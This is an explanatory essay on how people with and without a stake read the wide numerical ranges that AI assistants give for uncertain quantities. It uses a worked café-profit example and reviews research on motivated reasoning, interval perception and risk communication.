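# Wide uncertainty ranges from AI assistants and selective reading by motivated users

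## What would count as selective reading of a range?

When asked about an uncertain quantity, AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often give a range, which is a low and a high value that the assistant says the true figure lies between. Forecasters generally favour ranges because a single number doesn't show how wrong it may be. But a reader who hopes for a particular answer may pick the end of the range that suits them and treat it as the finding. Psychologists, economists and specialists in risk communication have studied parts of this problem, nearly always with human experts or printed forecasts as the source. There is much less direct evidence about ranges from AI assistants.

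Suppose a woman who wants to open a café asks an assistant what profit she can expect in the first year. The assistant answers "between -20,000 and 60,000 euros". She focuses on the 60,000 and starts looking at premises. Her partner, who would have to put in his savings and has never liked the idea, focuses on the -20,000. Each could quote the answer accurately. Whether either has misread it depends on what the range meant, which the assistant did not explain.

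### What a range does and does not tell its reader

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, defines an interval forecast as an upper and a lower limit between which the forecaster expects the future value to lie "with a prescribed probability". He gives the example of a sales manager who asks for a single target figure but faces two opposite risks, unsold stock and lost sales. A range at least lets the manager plan for both.

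The prescribed probability is the intended coverage, meaning the share of ranges of a given kind that should contain the true value. If a forecaster issues a hundred 90% ranges, about ninety should contain what later happens. Actual coverage is often lower. Chatfield warns that statistical forecasts tend to have ranges that are too narrow, and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports a similar shortfall when language models put ranges around their own estimates.

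A forecaster can add a central estimate, which is their single best guess, usually the median or the mean. A full forecast also describes which values inside the range are more likely than others. The café answer was a bare range because it gave no central estimate, no probability and no indication of which values were more likely. Its readers have to judge for themselves how likely the different values are. That judgment is called the reader's perceived distribution, and *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that it varies substantially among lay readers.

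To calculate the chances of passing various levels of profit, we can assume that the assistant's two figures are the limits of a 90% range with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on 20,000 euros. Each limit is 40,000 euros from the centre. *Prediction intervals*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, has a table of multipliers which shows that a 90% range under a normal curve extends about 1.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values spread) each way. With the slightly more precise multiplier 1.645, the standard deviation is 40,000 / 1.645, or about 24,300 euros.

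| First-year profit above (euros) | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| -20,000 | 95% |
| 0 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 66% |
| 20,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 34% |
| 40,000 | 21% |
| 60,000 | 5% |

On these assumptions, a profit close to 60,000 is only about a quarter as likely as a profit close to 20,000. An owner who plans on 60,000 and a partner who plans on -20,000 err by the same amount. Real forecasts may be lopsided (Chatfield advises checking the normality assumption before relying on it), but a symmetrical curve keeps the arithmetic simple.

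### Wanting an answer and being able to justify it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion by the wish to reach it. Most later work starts from a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). The review counts "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a reasoning task as a motive, and divides such motives into two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to use the methods they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, and tend to use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it.

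Accuracy goals help somewhat. In several of the experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. If the same is true of the café owner, telling her that she must defend her estimate to a bank would do little good once she has read the answer.

Directional goals have a limit that matters for how people read ranges. Kunda argues that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence to support it. In one experiment, students led to think that extraversion was beneficial rated themselves as more extraverted than students led to think the same about introversion. But extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.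 In another experiment, participants read a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Heavy caffeine consumers found its methods less sound than light consumers did, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones.

This limit is weaker when the evidence is vague. Kunda cites work by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who found that people are more likely to see themselves as above average on ambiguous traits than on clear-cut ones, and that this tendency weakens when they have to use a specific definition of the trait. A bare range seems similar. The owner would struggle to persuade anyone, including herself, that she will make 200,000 euros, because nothing in the assistant's answer supports that figure, but she would not have that trouble with 60,000, which the answer includes.

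She also has reason to want the truth, because her money depends on it. The two kinds of goal can operate together. Kunda describes an experiment in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, which suggests an accuracy goal, but they also liked that person better than the other two. So even if the owner studies the assistant's answer for an hour, that doesn't prove she has read it impartially.

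Most of Kunda's evidence predates the stricter research standards that psychologists adopted after many published findings failed to replicate. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) conclude that the basic effect has nonetheless held up across many topics and designs, but that nearly everything about how it works is unsettled. Researchers disagree about whether a material interest, such as the café owner's interest in the 60,000 euros, is enough to set off motivated reasoning, or whether a person's self-image has to be involved, such as her wish to be someone who can run a café. They also disagree about whether a motive changes the kind of argument people construct or only how hard they look, so that they accept welcome information quickly and scrutinize unwelcome information. And it is often unclear whether a bias in a given experiment comes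 from motivation at all, because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true.

Theorists also disagree about what unbiased reasoning would be. Some think it rational to look harder for flaws in evidence that conflicts with a well-founded view, while others hold that people should judge evidence the same way whether or not they like its conclusion. Hutmacher and his co-authors add the practical difficulty that many experiments have no correct answer to compare responses with. When a participant rates the strength of a study on a scale, for example, nobody can say what the right score is. This is less of a problem for numerical forecasts. If the assistant had stated its whole distribution, anyone could check whether the owner's reading matched it.

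### A definition, and three things that resemble it

Selective reading means giving the congenial end of a range more weight than the source's information warrants, because the reader wants it to be true. The congenial end is the one that fits what the reader wants to believe. For the owner this is 60,000, and for the partner it is -20,000 because a poor forecast gives him grounds to refuse, even though he would hate to lose the money. A stake is a reason to want one answer to be true, such as money, hope, fear or group loyalty.

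It is hard to say what estimate a bare range "warrants", or to fault a single reader's guess, because the two numbers are compatible with many different distributions. Comparing readers avoids this problem. Kunda notes that one way to detect a directional goal is to give the same message to people with opposite goals. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to the role of owner or partner, show everyone the same sentence, and find that the owners' estimates are reliably higher. The roles must have produced the difference, because the sentence did not vary. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, report that motivations and worldviews affect how people perceive the distribution inside an ambiguous range.

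Outside an experiment, what looks like selective reading can have several innocent explanations. The owner may know more than the assistant. If she managed the previous café at the same address and saw its accounts, she could sensibly arrive at an estimate of 40,000 by combining the range with her own evidence, without wishful thinking.

Caution is harder to separate from selective reading. The partner may agree that 20,000 is the best guess and still refuse, because a loss of 20,000 would force the couple to give up their flat. He then gives the low end a great deal of weight in his decision, even though his best guess is still in the middle. Anyone who saw only the refusal might take him for a pessimist. *From subjective probabilities to decision weights* argues more generally that the weights researchers infer from people's choices reflect more than perceived probability, and links them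 to the unequal consequences of guessing too high and guessing too low. The remedy is to ask people separately what they expect and what they would do.

Even then the boundary can be unclear, because some philosophers think the consequences of being wrong affect what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and needs far more evidence to accept that its makers exploit farmers than to accept that they do not. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, a mistake would damage his credibility, so he would take the bad news more seriously. The same account covers a jealous husband who convinces himself, on little evidence, of an affair he does not want to be real, which philosophers call "twisted" self-deception. A partner who fears ruin so much that he comes to expect it is more like the jealous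 husband than like a prudent investor. On the definition above, he counts as a selective reader only if he also wants the low figure to be right, perhaps because it would end the argument.

A user may also report the top of a range because she misunderstands it. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021) describes an experiment in which Savelli and Joslyn showed people a temperature forecast with a bracket marking an 80% range. Although a key explained the numbers, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. Dashed lines and blurred ends did not help. When participants got the same information as text alone, 94% identified the intended temperatures correctly. Assistants mostly answer in text, so such mistakes may be less common with them, but someone asking about a café could still take -20,000 for the result of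 a slow winter and 60,000 for where she will stand by the end of the year. She would then report 60,000 as her forecast even if she had no wish to open a café.

### Measuring the lean

A number helps in comparing readers. The lean is the distance of a reader's best guess from the centre of the range, divided by half the range's width, and it counts as positive when the guess lies towards the congenial end. If the owner expects 40,000 euros, her lean is

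(40,000 - 20,000) / 40,000 = 0.5.

A partner who expects to break even also has a lean of 0.5, because his congenial end lies in the other direction. A reader who stays at the centre has a lean of 0, and one who adopts the congenial end has a lean of 1. An owner who expects only 10,000 has a lean of -0.25. Dividing by the half-width puts narrow and wide ranges on one scale, but it hides the size of the error in euros, which is twice as large for the same lean when the range is twice as wide.

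The lean measures where a guess falls but doesn't show how the person reached it. The former manager who knows the accounts scores 0.5, and so does someone who is only being hopeful. The lean can also miss a real distortion. If the assistant's distribution had been lopsided, with a central estimate of 10,000, an owner who guessed 20,000 would have a lean of 0 and still be too hopeful. The lean would also be 0 if her best guess was 20,000 but she believed 60,000 was far more likely than the assistant's distribution implies.

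### Four links from the answer to the lease

A wide range does harm through selective reading only if four conditions hold, and researchers can test each separately. The range must allow more than one reading. The reader must have a stake in the answer, unlike someone who asks about café profits out of idle curiosity. That stake must shift what the reader believes, and the shift must change what the reader does.

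The belief link is hard to establish because people may quote a figure they don't believe. An owner who quotes 60,000 to her bank may privately expect 20,000, in which case she is trying to sell the plan and has not fooled herself. Researchers can offer money for accurate estimates to find out what people really expect. But Hutmacher and his co-authors note that incentives for accuracy can reduce motivated reasoning, so the payment may shrink the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

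Whether a shifted belief matters in practice depends on the decision. Suppose the owner needs a first-year profit of at least 30,000 euros to live on and will sign a lease only if her chances are better than even. Under the assistant's assumed distribution, the chance is 34%, so she should not sign. If she reads the range wishfully and shifts the whole curve up to centre on 40,000 euros, she will put the chance at 66% and sign. But if she needs only 10,000 euros, the same shift raises her estimate from 66% to 89%, and she signs either way.

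## What do readers with nothing at stake take a range to mean?

The café owner's hopes explain why she settles on 60,000 euros only if people with no stake in the café would read the same answer differently. Such people disagree a good deal about what a range means, and some favour one end even though they don't care which figure turns out to be right.

### Flat, centre-heavy and end-heavy readings

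In three studies, Dieckmann and colleagues showed lay readers numerical ranges and asked how likely they thought the values inside were. Readers could choose a flat shape, in which all values are equally likely, a centre-heavy shape like the normal curve, or an end-heavy shape, in which values near the two limits are the most likely. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) describe this work in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a manual for the European Food Safety Authority. They report that about as many readers chose the flat shape as the centre-heavy one, and that few chose the end-heavy one. The results were similar whether the range described an outcome, such as a profit, or a probability, such as the chance that a business closes. Readers who were better with numbers chose the centre-heavy shape more often, as did readers who were given a best estimate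 with a confidence level.

Readers can quite reasonably treat all the values in a range as equally likely when the source gives no hint that some are likelier than others. But many people do this even when the source has indicated which values are likelier.

Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 200 psychology students the average yearly rainfall of some fictitious towns with a range around it. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance of a total between 18 and 42. The students estimated the chance that next year's total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, and the researchers worked out which shape best fitted each student's three answers. The ranges all implied the same bell curve and differed only in their coverage and therefore their width. Of the 194 students who gave usable answers, a flat shape fitted best for 32 with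 60% ranges, 85 with 90% ranges and 94 with 95% ranges. Those 94 students put the chance of a total within 6 inches of the average at under 50%, about 20 percentage points below the correct 68%.

Classifying each student from three answers is imprecise, but the rise from 32 to 94 is too large for that to explain. The rise is also a problem for forecasters, who usually give 90% or 95% ranges because outcomes seldom fall outside them.

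The two teams disagree about numeracy. In the rainfall experiment, the students with the best mathematics scores were more prone to flat readings. The tasks may explain the difference. Rinne and Mazzocco asked for intuitive percentages in under 20 seconds. A numerate student in a hurry might assign half the probability to half the width, which implies a flat shape, and still pick the bell curve from a set of pictures. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* reports that people who looked at drawn ranges reasoned as if the values roughly followed a normal curve, so the format probably matters too.

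### What each reading does to the café decision

On the bell-shaped reading, the owner has about a 34% chance of making the 30,000 euros she needs. A reader who treats every value in the range as equally likely would put the chance at 37.5%, because 30,000 of the range's 80,000 euros lie between 30,000 and 60,000. The two readings are practically the same for this decision.

An end-heavy reading moves the figure much further. The size of the change depends on how strongly the values are concentrated near the limits. This calculation assumes that the likelihood of a value is proportional to the square of its distance from the centre. If x is the distance of the target above the centre, divided by half the range's width, the chance of passing the target is (1 - x³) / 2. For a target of 30,000 euros, x is 10,000 / 40,000, or 0.25, and the chance is 49%.

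| First-year result (euros) | Bell-shaped | Flat | End-heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A loss | 21% | 25% | 44% |
| Profit above 30,000 | 34% | 37.5% | 49% |
| Profit above 50,000 | 11% | 12.5% | 29% |

The end-heavy reader expects roughly twice the chance of a loss and more than twice the chance of a very good result. But 30,000 lies above the centre of the range, so no symmetrical reading can put the chance of passing it above 50%. An owner who signs the lease only if her chance of passing 30,000 is better than even would refuse on all three readings. To sign, she would have to think the upper half of the range likelier than the lower half. If she were willing to sign at 40%, though, the end-heavy reading would be enough to change her decision.

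End-heavy readers also complicate the measurement of lean. Rinne and Mazzocco did not test for an end-heavy shape because they thought it highly implausible that anyone would infer one, but a minority of Dieckmann's participants did. Someone who reads the café range this way and has to name the most likely profit must pick a figure near -20,000 or near 60,000. Their lean would then be close to -1 or 1 even if they had no stake in the café. The same person should say 20,000 if asked for the average profit over many such cafés. An experimenter who wants to detect wishful reading therefore has to choose carefully between the two questions.

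### Taking the highest figure as the true one

Research on environmental risk has found a more lopsided reading. *Lay views on uncertainty in environmental health risk assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1998) gave a long questionnaire to 280 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reports that the main scenario, about a chemical in drinking water, gave the most likely added risk of cancer as 1 in a million, within a range from zero to 10 in a million. About half of the respondents agreed that the highest number was the correct one.

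That result probably overstates what people believed. Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire is easy, and some respondents may have meant only that it is safer to plan for the worst. *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (Johnson and Slovic, 2003) reports that when people had to estimate the community's risk themselves, 14% put it at or above the upper limit. That is still a sizeable group, given that the message gave them no reason to go so high.

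Their reasons often concerned the source. Half of the Oregon respondents agreed that the government makes announcements about environmental issues only when the risk is high. Some didn't believe a lower limit of zero. Johnson later surveyed 213 people living within a mile of a factory in New Jersey, using a scenario in which the estimates came from industry. These respondents' own estimates also tended towards the high end. When asked why the experts had given a range, 44% said the experts didn't know the risk, and 32% suspected deception, usually to make the risk look smaller.

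The Oregon students are a better baseline than the factory neighbours, who had plenty at stake. The students were reading about an imaginary chemical and had nothing to gain from a high number. If they thought that officials play risks down, they had reason to go above the official best guess. A reader who suspects that chatbots give rosy answers could move towards the low end of the café range for the same reason. In an experiment that recorded only the final estimate, this reader would look just like the reluctant partner.

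### Half a range

A source can also give only one limit. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes a climate scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". Literally, this allows any figure from 1.5 upwards. But listeners normally assume that speakers are as informative as they can be, a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. A scientist who expected 4 degrees would have named a higher minimum, so listeners can infer that the scientist expects a figure fairly close to 1.5, perhaps 1.7.

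The inference works well only when the source follows the rule. Suppose the café would need to earn only 10,000 euros, and the assistant tells the owner that her chance of passing that figure is "more than 30%". This is true, since the chance under the bell-shaped forecast is 66%. But she will probably take it to mean about 35%, and turn down a lease she would have signed if she had known the actual number.

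The choice of limit also suggests a direction. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" brings a crowd to mind, while "less than 200" implies that too few came. An assistant could summarise its café forecast as "very probably more than -20,000" or "very probably less than 60,000". Each statement has a 95% probability of being true, but each may lead the owner to think of figures near the limit it gives. Researchers have seldom studied one-sided limits, so it is uncertain how strongly people respond to such wording.

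### The price of a wide range

A forecaster can make a range as likely as they like to contain the outcome by widening it. The same assumed forecast from the assistant supports a 50% range of about 3,600 to 36,400 euros, a 90% range of -20,000 to 60,000 and a 99% range of about -42,600 to 82,600. The 99% range will almost never be wrong, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to rent premises. The 50% range is more useful, though it misses half the time. Teigen describes this as a trade-off between precision and accuracy, and credits the idea to Yaniv and Foster.

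Listeners tend to take a wide range as a sign that the forecaster is less certain and has less advanced models. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) told 250 Americans about two geologists predicting how far lava would flow from a volcano. One gave a range of 25 to 35 kilometres and the other 5 to 55. Some participants also learned that both experts thought 30 kilometres most likely. Of all participants, 88% judged the expert with the narrow range to be more certain, and 87% thought that expert had more advanced prediction models. Nothing in the story supported either conclusion, because the experts might have chosen different levels of coverage.

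Participants then learned how far the lava had flowed. They rated the wide forecast as about equally correct whether the flow stopped at 45 kilometres or at 55, the edge of the range, and rated it lower only when the flow reached 65. Knowing that the expert considered 30 kilometres the most likely distance made no difference. People seemed to judge the forecast only by whether the outcome fell within the range.

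In a second experiment, about a flood, the researchers stated how likely each range was to contain the outcome. One geologist gave 4 to 7 kilometres with 50% probability, and the other gave 2 to 9 kilometres with 90% probability. This reversed the first impression, and 87% of participants considered the expert with the wide range more certain. But when the flood ended outside the narrow range and inside the wide one, participants still rated the narrow forecast as mostly wrong, at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.1 for the wide one. A 50% range should miss half the time, so a single miss is very weak evidence against it.

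People can recognise both the drawback and the advantage of a wide range if the question points them to it. In a study of climate projections that Teigen reviews, participants found wide ranges less informative and more uncertain, but most also judged them more certain to be correct. Opinions of a source that gives a range are also mixed. Van der Bles and her co-authors cite a reanalysis in which 25% to 49% of participants, depending on the study, took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty* adds that people often blame uncertainty on incompetent or self-interested scientists, when it usually arises because the risks are hard to calculate.

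The café case shows what a forecaster gains by sounding sure. A consultant could look at the same evidence as the assistant and promise a profit of 15,000 to 25,000 euros. By the assistant's forecast, that range has only a 16% chance of containing the result, but until the café opens, the consultant will probably seem better informed than the assistant.

### When the source has a reason to be vague

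In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) studied sources that, unlike those discussed so far, had a reason to mislead. They assigned 158 people in a Munich laboratory to be senders or receivers and had them play 15 rounds of a disclosure game with changing partners. In each round the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and the receiver tried to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Senders could not lie. In one version of the game they could send any interval that contained their number, or say nothing. In the other they had to reveal the exact number or say nothing.

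A sender whose number is 2 does best to report "between 2 and 5". A receiver who thinks about the sender's motives will realise that anyone with a higher number would have raised the lower limit, and will guess 2. A receiver who ignores those motives will guess the midpoint, 3.5.

Most senders understood the game. For nearly every number, the most common message was the one theory predicts, running from the true number up to 5. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the interval and at its exact middle. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the interval to 1 at the top, guesses averaged 0.25 while the true numbers averaged 0.13. The researchers classified roughly half of the receivers as naive. The receivers wanted only to be accurate and every message they saw was true, but on average they still overestimated.

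Requiring senders to be exact had mixed effects. Senders disclosed their number only about half of the time, compared with three quarters when they could use intervals, but naive receivers made smaller mistakes. Across all receivers, the improvement was not statistically significant, though it was when the researchers left out rounds in which senders had played badly.

The naive receivers took the middle of the range, as a sensible reader of the café forecast would. The middle is a good guess when the source has placed the limits evenly around its own best estimate, but a bad one when the source has stretched the range in a direction that suits it. A franchise company that knows its new cafés typically lose 15,000 euros in their first year, and that one once made 60,000, could truthfully advertise first-year results "between -20,000 and 60,000 euros". Receivers in Munich became more sceptical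 over the 15 rounds because they saw the true number after each one, whereas the café owner would see hers only after she had signed the lease.

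## Do readers with a stake lean towards the end they prefer?

The receivers in the Munich game earned more for accurate guesses and had no reason to hope for a high number, whereas the café owner does. Researchers have mostly used climate and health forecasts to test whether such hopes affect how people read uncertain statements, because it is easy to find people who want or expect different things from them. Such people tend to read the same statement differently, with some exceptions, but most of the studies can't separate what readers wanted from what they already believed. The statements came from scientists, public bodies or the researchers themselves, and none came from an AI assistant.

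### Sceptics and believers reading the same range

In the two studies closest to the café problem, Dieckmann and colleagues linked the way people read ambiguous ranges to their motivations and worldviews. Van der Bles and colleagues report that people's earlier beliefs about global warming shifted their perceived distributions towards those beliefs. Pearson's (2018) University of Oslo master's thesis, *Investigating single bound probability estimates*, illustrates the finding with a forecast that the sea will rise by 10 to 30 inches. A climate sceptic may argue that the lower figures are more likely, while someone convinced that the climate is changing may favour the higher ones.

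Even a modest shift could matter to a town whose sea wall can cope with a rise of 25 inches. Suppose the sceptic thinks 10 inches is the most likely figure, with the likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at 30. The sceptic would then put the chance of a rise above x inches at ((30 - x) / 20)², or about 6% for 25 inches. If the believer thinks 30 inches is the most likely figure, with the likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at 10, the believer would put the chance of a rise above 25 inches at about 44%.

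| Reader | Average rise expected (inches) | Chance of more than 25 inches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 16.7 | 6% |
| Treats all values as equally likely | 20 | 25% |
| Believer | 23.3 | 44% |

The sceptic and the believer, both invented readers, each lean by only 0.33 when measured by the average rise they expect. But the believer thinks the wall is seven times as likely to be too low as the sceptic does. The abstract of the Dieckmann studies doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the shift, and neither do the reviews that describe the work.

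Keating and Fan (2024), in *Ambiguity Undermines Persuasive Effectiveness*, describe the ambiguity in these studies as a lack of scientific consensus about how to interpret the information. If experts can't agree on which values are more likely, readers have little to go on except what they already think.

To check whether differences in ability explained the effect, Dieckmann's team controlled for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the effect remained. Numeracy was never a very promising explanation, because it mainly affects whether people see a range as flat or centre-heavy. Both shapes are symmetrical, so seeing one rather than the other doesn't move anyone towards the high or low end.

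Being good with numbers may not prevent this bias either. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictitious studies, and their judgments tended to fit their attitudes to climate change. More numerate participants were better at distinguishing the two studies' outcomes. The researchers found no significant evidence that numeracy reduced the effect of people's attitudes on their judgments, but they considered that result inconclusive.

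Some participants in the Dieckmann studies also saw a graph of the correct distribution. Hart and colleagues report that the graph weakened the motivated readings, and that the researchers described the effect as eliminated in one instance. Participants who saw a bell-shaped curve with an explanation were less likely to say that the extreme values were the most likely, though some still did. Hart and colleagues conclude that people interpret uncertainty in a motivated way only when they have the opportunity. That is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because some motivated reading remained even when a graph removed that opportunity.

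It also matters whether participants thought they were being asked which values the source considers likely or which values they consider likely themselves. According to Hart and colleagues, an older experiment by Ibrekk and Morgan is the only one that explicitly asked what the assessor was trying to communicate. With a curve in front of her, the café owner could hardly deny that the assistant's forecast shows 20,000 euros as more likely than 60,000. She could still believe that her own café will do better than the forecast, so a graph that corrects her reading of it would not necessarily change her plans.

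### Averages that hide opposite movements

Researchers can miss selective reading if they look only at averages. Kuhn (1997), in *Interpreting Uncertainty*, a psychology dissertation, studied hypothetical environmental risks. Only some scenarios included information about how uncertain the assessment was. This information did not change the average level of perceived risk, but its influence depended on people's attitudes.

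The two results are compatible. For example, ten people might all rate a risk at 50 out of 100 when they see a single figure. If they saw a range instead, the five who worry about pollution might go up to 60 and the five who worry about regulation might go down to 40. The average would still be 50, although every rating had changed. A test that compared only the averages would find no effect.

Kuhn returned to the subject in *Message Format and Audience Values* (2000). Van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuhn with a relatively small group of students, who read about five environmental hazards in four formats. The formats included a single figure, a verbal statement of uncertainty and a numerical range. Format had no overall effect on the students' trust in science or government.

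Hart and colleagues report that environmentally minded readers did not perceive a greater risk when Kuhn gave a best estimate and added in words that it was uncertain because knowledge was incomplete. *Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Science Communication* similarly reports that people who were told a risk estimate was uncertain for lack of knowledge perceived the same risk as a control group that heard nothing about uncertainty. One possible reason is that a best estimate with a caveat, unlike a range from zero to 10 in a million, contains no alarming number for readers to adopt.

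Perceived risk is an imperfect measure of how people read a number. Two people may agree that a chemical causes one extra cancer in a million, and the one who cares more about rivers may still rate the risk higher. But that difference in values should appear whether the estimate is a single figure or a range. If the gap between environmentalists and others is wider with a range, it must be partly due to the range.

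### Probability words as ranges

A probability word also covers a range of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. When Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret sentences from the panel's reports, the typical answer for "very likely" was only about 65–75%, according to van der Bles and colleagues. Answers varied widely, and the differences were associated with what people already believed about climate change. Pearson notes that 58% of participants gave interpretations that conflicted with the panel's definitions, even though they had a table of those definitions.

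Much of this misreading probably has nothing to do with stakes. Hart and colleagues report that people also overestimate the low probabilities that the panel's words express, so readers seem to shift all their estimates towards the middle of the scale. Only the differences between people with different beliefs bear on selective reading. These readers also went well outside the panel's range, which is more drastic than choosing one end of it. "Very likely" means 90% to 100%, so someone who takes it to mean 70% is 25 points below the centre of the range, or five times its half-width.

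Readers' beliefs about how serious an event would be may also affect the probability they attach to a word such as "likely". Hart and colleagues cite some studies in which people gave the same word a higher probability when the event was severe, and others in which they gave it a lower one. Someone who expects climate change to be catastrophic might therefore read "likely" differently from someone who expects a mild inconvenience, even if neither cared which of them was right.

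Quantity words cause similar trouble. Van der Bles and colleagues report that people take "the majority of climate scientists" to mean around 60% of them, when the writer typically means 90% to 100%. The lower reading is literally correct, since 60% is a majority. The phrase gives only a lower limit, and readers given a single limit usually settle on a figure just inside it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that the reader wants scientists to disagree. Adding the intended number brings people's readings closer to what the writer meant.

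### When bad news is welcome

The end of a forecast that suits a reader's views can be the one that predicts more harm. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied how people revise their beliefs after receiving new evidence about climate change. Some participants were unsure that humans are changing the climate and did not favour an international agreement to reduce emissions. They revised their beliefs when they unexpectedly learned that temperatures would probably rise less than previously thought, but not when they learned that they would probably rise more. Participants who strongly believed in man-made climate change and favoured an agreement responded far more to the bad news than to the good.

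Like the café owner's partner, the strong believers could dread a hotter planet and still have a reason to welcome evidence that it was coming. A worse forecast strengthens the case for a policy they support and suggests that they were right to worry. A researcher who assumed that everyone prefers the optimistic end of a range would misclassify them as unusually impartial or unusually gloomy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this kind of updating can widen disagreement. A doubter expects 2 degrees of warming and a believer expects 4. Both read a report that predicts 1 degree and then another that predicts 5. If they move halfway towards each figure in turn, the doubter ends at 3.25 degrees and the believer at 3.75, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 degrees to 0.5. Now suppose each moves halfway towards the figure they welcome and ignores the other. The doubter ends at 1.5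 and the believer at 4.5, so the gap grows to 3 degrees. The believers studied by Sunstein and colleagues were less extreme and did not completely ignore predictions of less warming, but the researchers also conclude that varied evidence may increase polarisation.

A forecast of "1 to 5 degrees" combines both reports in one sentence, but readers may not treat it the same way. They have to accept or resist separate reports one figure at a time, whereas they can accept a whole range and dwell on the part they like. The asymmetry also has a more charitable explanation. Someone who has read many studies that predict strong warming has some reason to doubt a new one that predicts very little, whatever they hope is true.

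### Cancer risks and optimists

Almost everybody wants a low risk of cancer. If wishes alone determined how people read ranges, someone told that their risk is "somewhere between 5% and 13%" would worry less than someone told "9%", because they could focus on the 5%.

Han and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Van der Bles and colleagues describe focus groups in which Han's team discussed the risk of colon cancer with 48 American adults, stating it as a single figure and as a range. The range worried most of them more, although some were less worried by it or indifferent. In later experiments, people who read the range as text reported more worry and a higher perceived risk than people who got only a single figure. Worry and perceived risk fell when a bar graph showed the range, but a further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph,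 so the effect of the graph is uncertain.

The rise in worry conflicts with any simple theory of wishful reading. It might reflect a dislike of unknown odds, which psychologists have observed in many other settings. Distrust of the source seems a less likely cause, because Han's participants found the range about as credible as the single figure. But the Oregon residents who placed a chemical's risk near the top of its range often suspected that the government was understating it.

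Optimists, people who generally expect things to turn out well, were an exception. They reported less worry after seeing a range than after seeing a single figure. Some of them may have picked out the 5%, but they could also have accepted 9% as the best guess and minded the uncertainty less. Someone who exercises, has never smoked and has no family history of the disease might have good reason to place herself near the low end. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to ask optimists which figure they think applies to them, and why.

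Optimism is also different from having a stake. Optimists and pessimists have equally strong reasons to want a low risk of cancer. If the optimists did favour the low end, their wish to be healthy cannot fully explain it, because the pessimists shared that wish. So two café owners with the same savings at risk may read the assistant's answer quite differently.

### Rejecting an answer instead of rereading it

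A reader who dislikes a forecast can decide that the forecaster is unreliable instead of looking for a comfortable number within the range. In two studies by Pearson, with 101 and 92 participants, people read climate forecasts that gave only an upper or a lower limit for a probability, such as "more than 60% likely". After a delay, they judged how credible the forecasts were and tried to recall them. In the second study, climate sceptics with hierarchical and individualistic worldviews, who tend to favour established authority and personal freedom over equality and collective action, found the forecasts less credible than believers did.

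Very few participants remembered that the probability had been stated as "more than" or "less than" a number. Pearson tested one-sided limits, and people may remember full ranges better. If they don't, the café owner could forget the range without any wishful thinking. A week after asking the assistant, she may remember 60,000 euros but forget that it was the upper limit.

Keating and Fan tested directly whether ambiguity makes people more defensive. They started from the theory that people resist a message more when its topic matters to their sense of who they are (ego involvement). According to the theory, this resistance should be weaker when the message leaves no doubt about what experts think.

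In the first experiment, 112 students answered questions about drinking at their university, and nearly all of them then saw a message that appeared to come from the state health department. The clear version implied that scientists agreed, while the more ambiguous version mentioned a lack of consensus. Students with higher ego involvement were more inclined to argue back against the ambiguous version (a correlation of 0.42), but the correlation was only 0.07 for the clear version. The full analysis, which also accounted for students' earlier beliefs, found no reliable difference between the versions, although the two correlations look like what the theory predicts.

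The second experiment used 591 American adults, stronger wording and two more divisive topics (face masks on public transport and a ban on semiautomatic weapons). The only significant interaction contradicted the theory, because the link between ego involvement and arguing back differed more between opponents and supporters of the message when the message was clear than when it was ambiguous. Ambiguity mostly made the messages less persuasive. On seven-point scales, participants who saw the ambiguous version argued back more (3.06 versus 2.42) and trusted the source less (4.91 versus 5.23).

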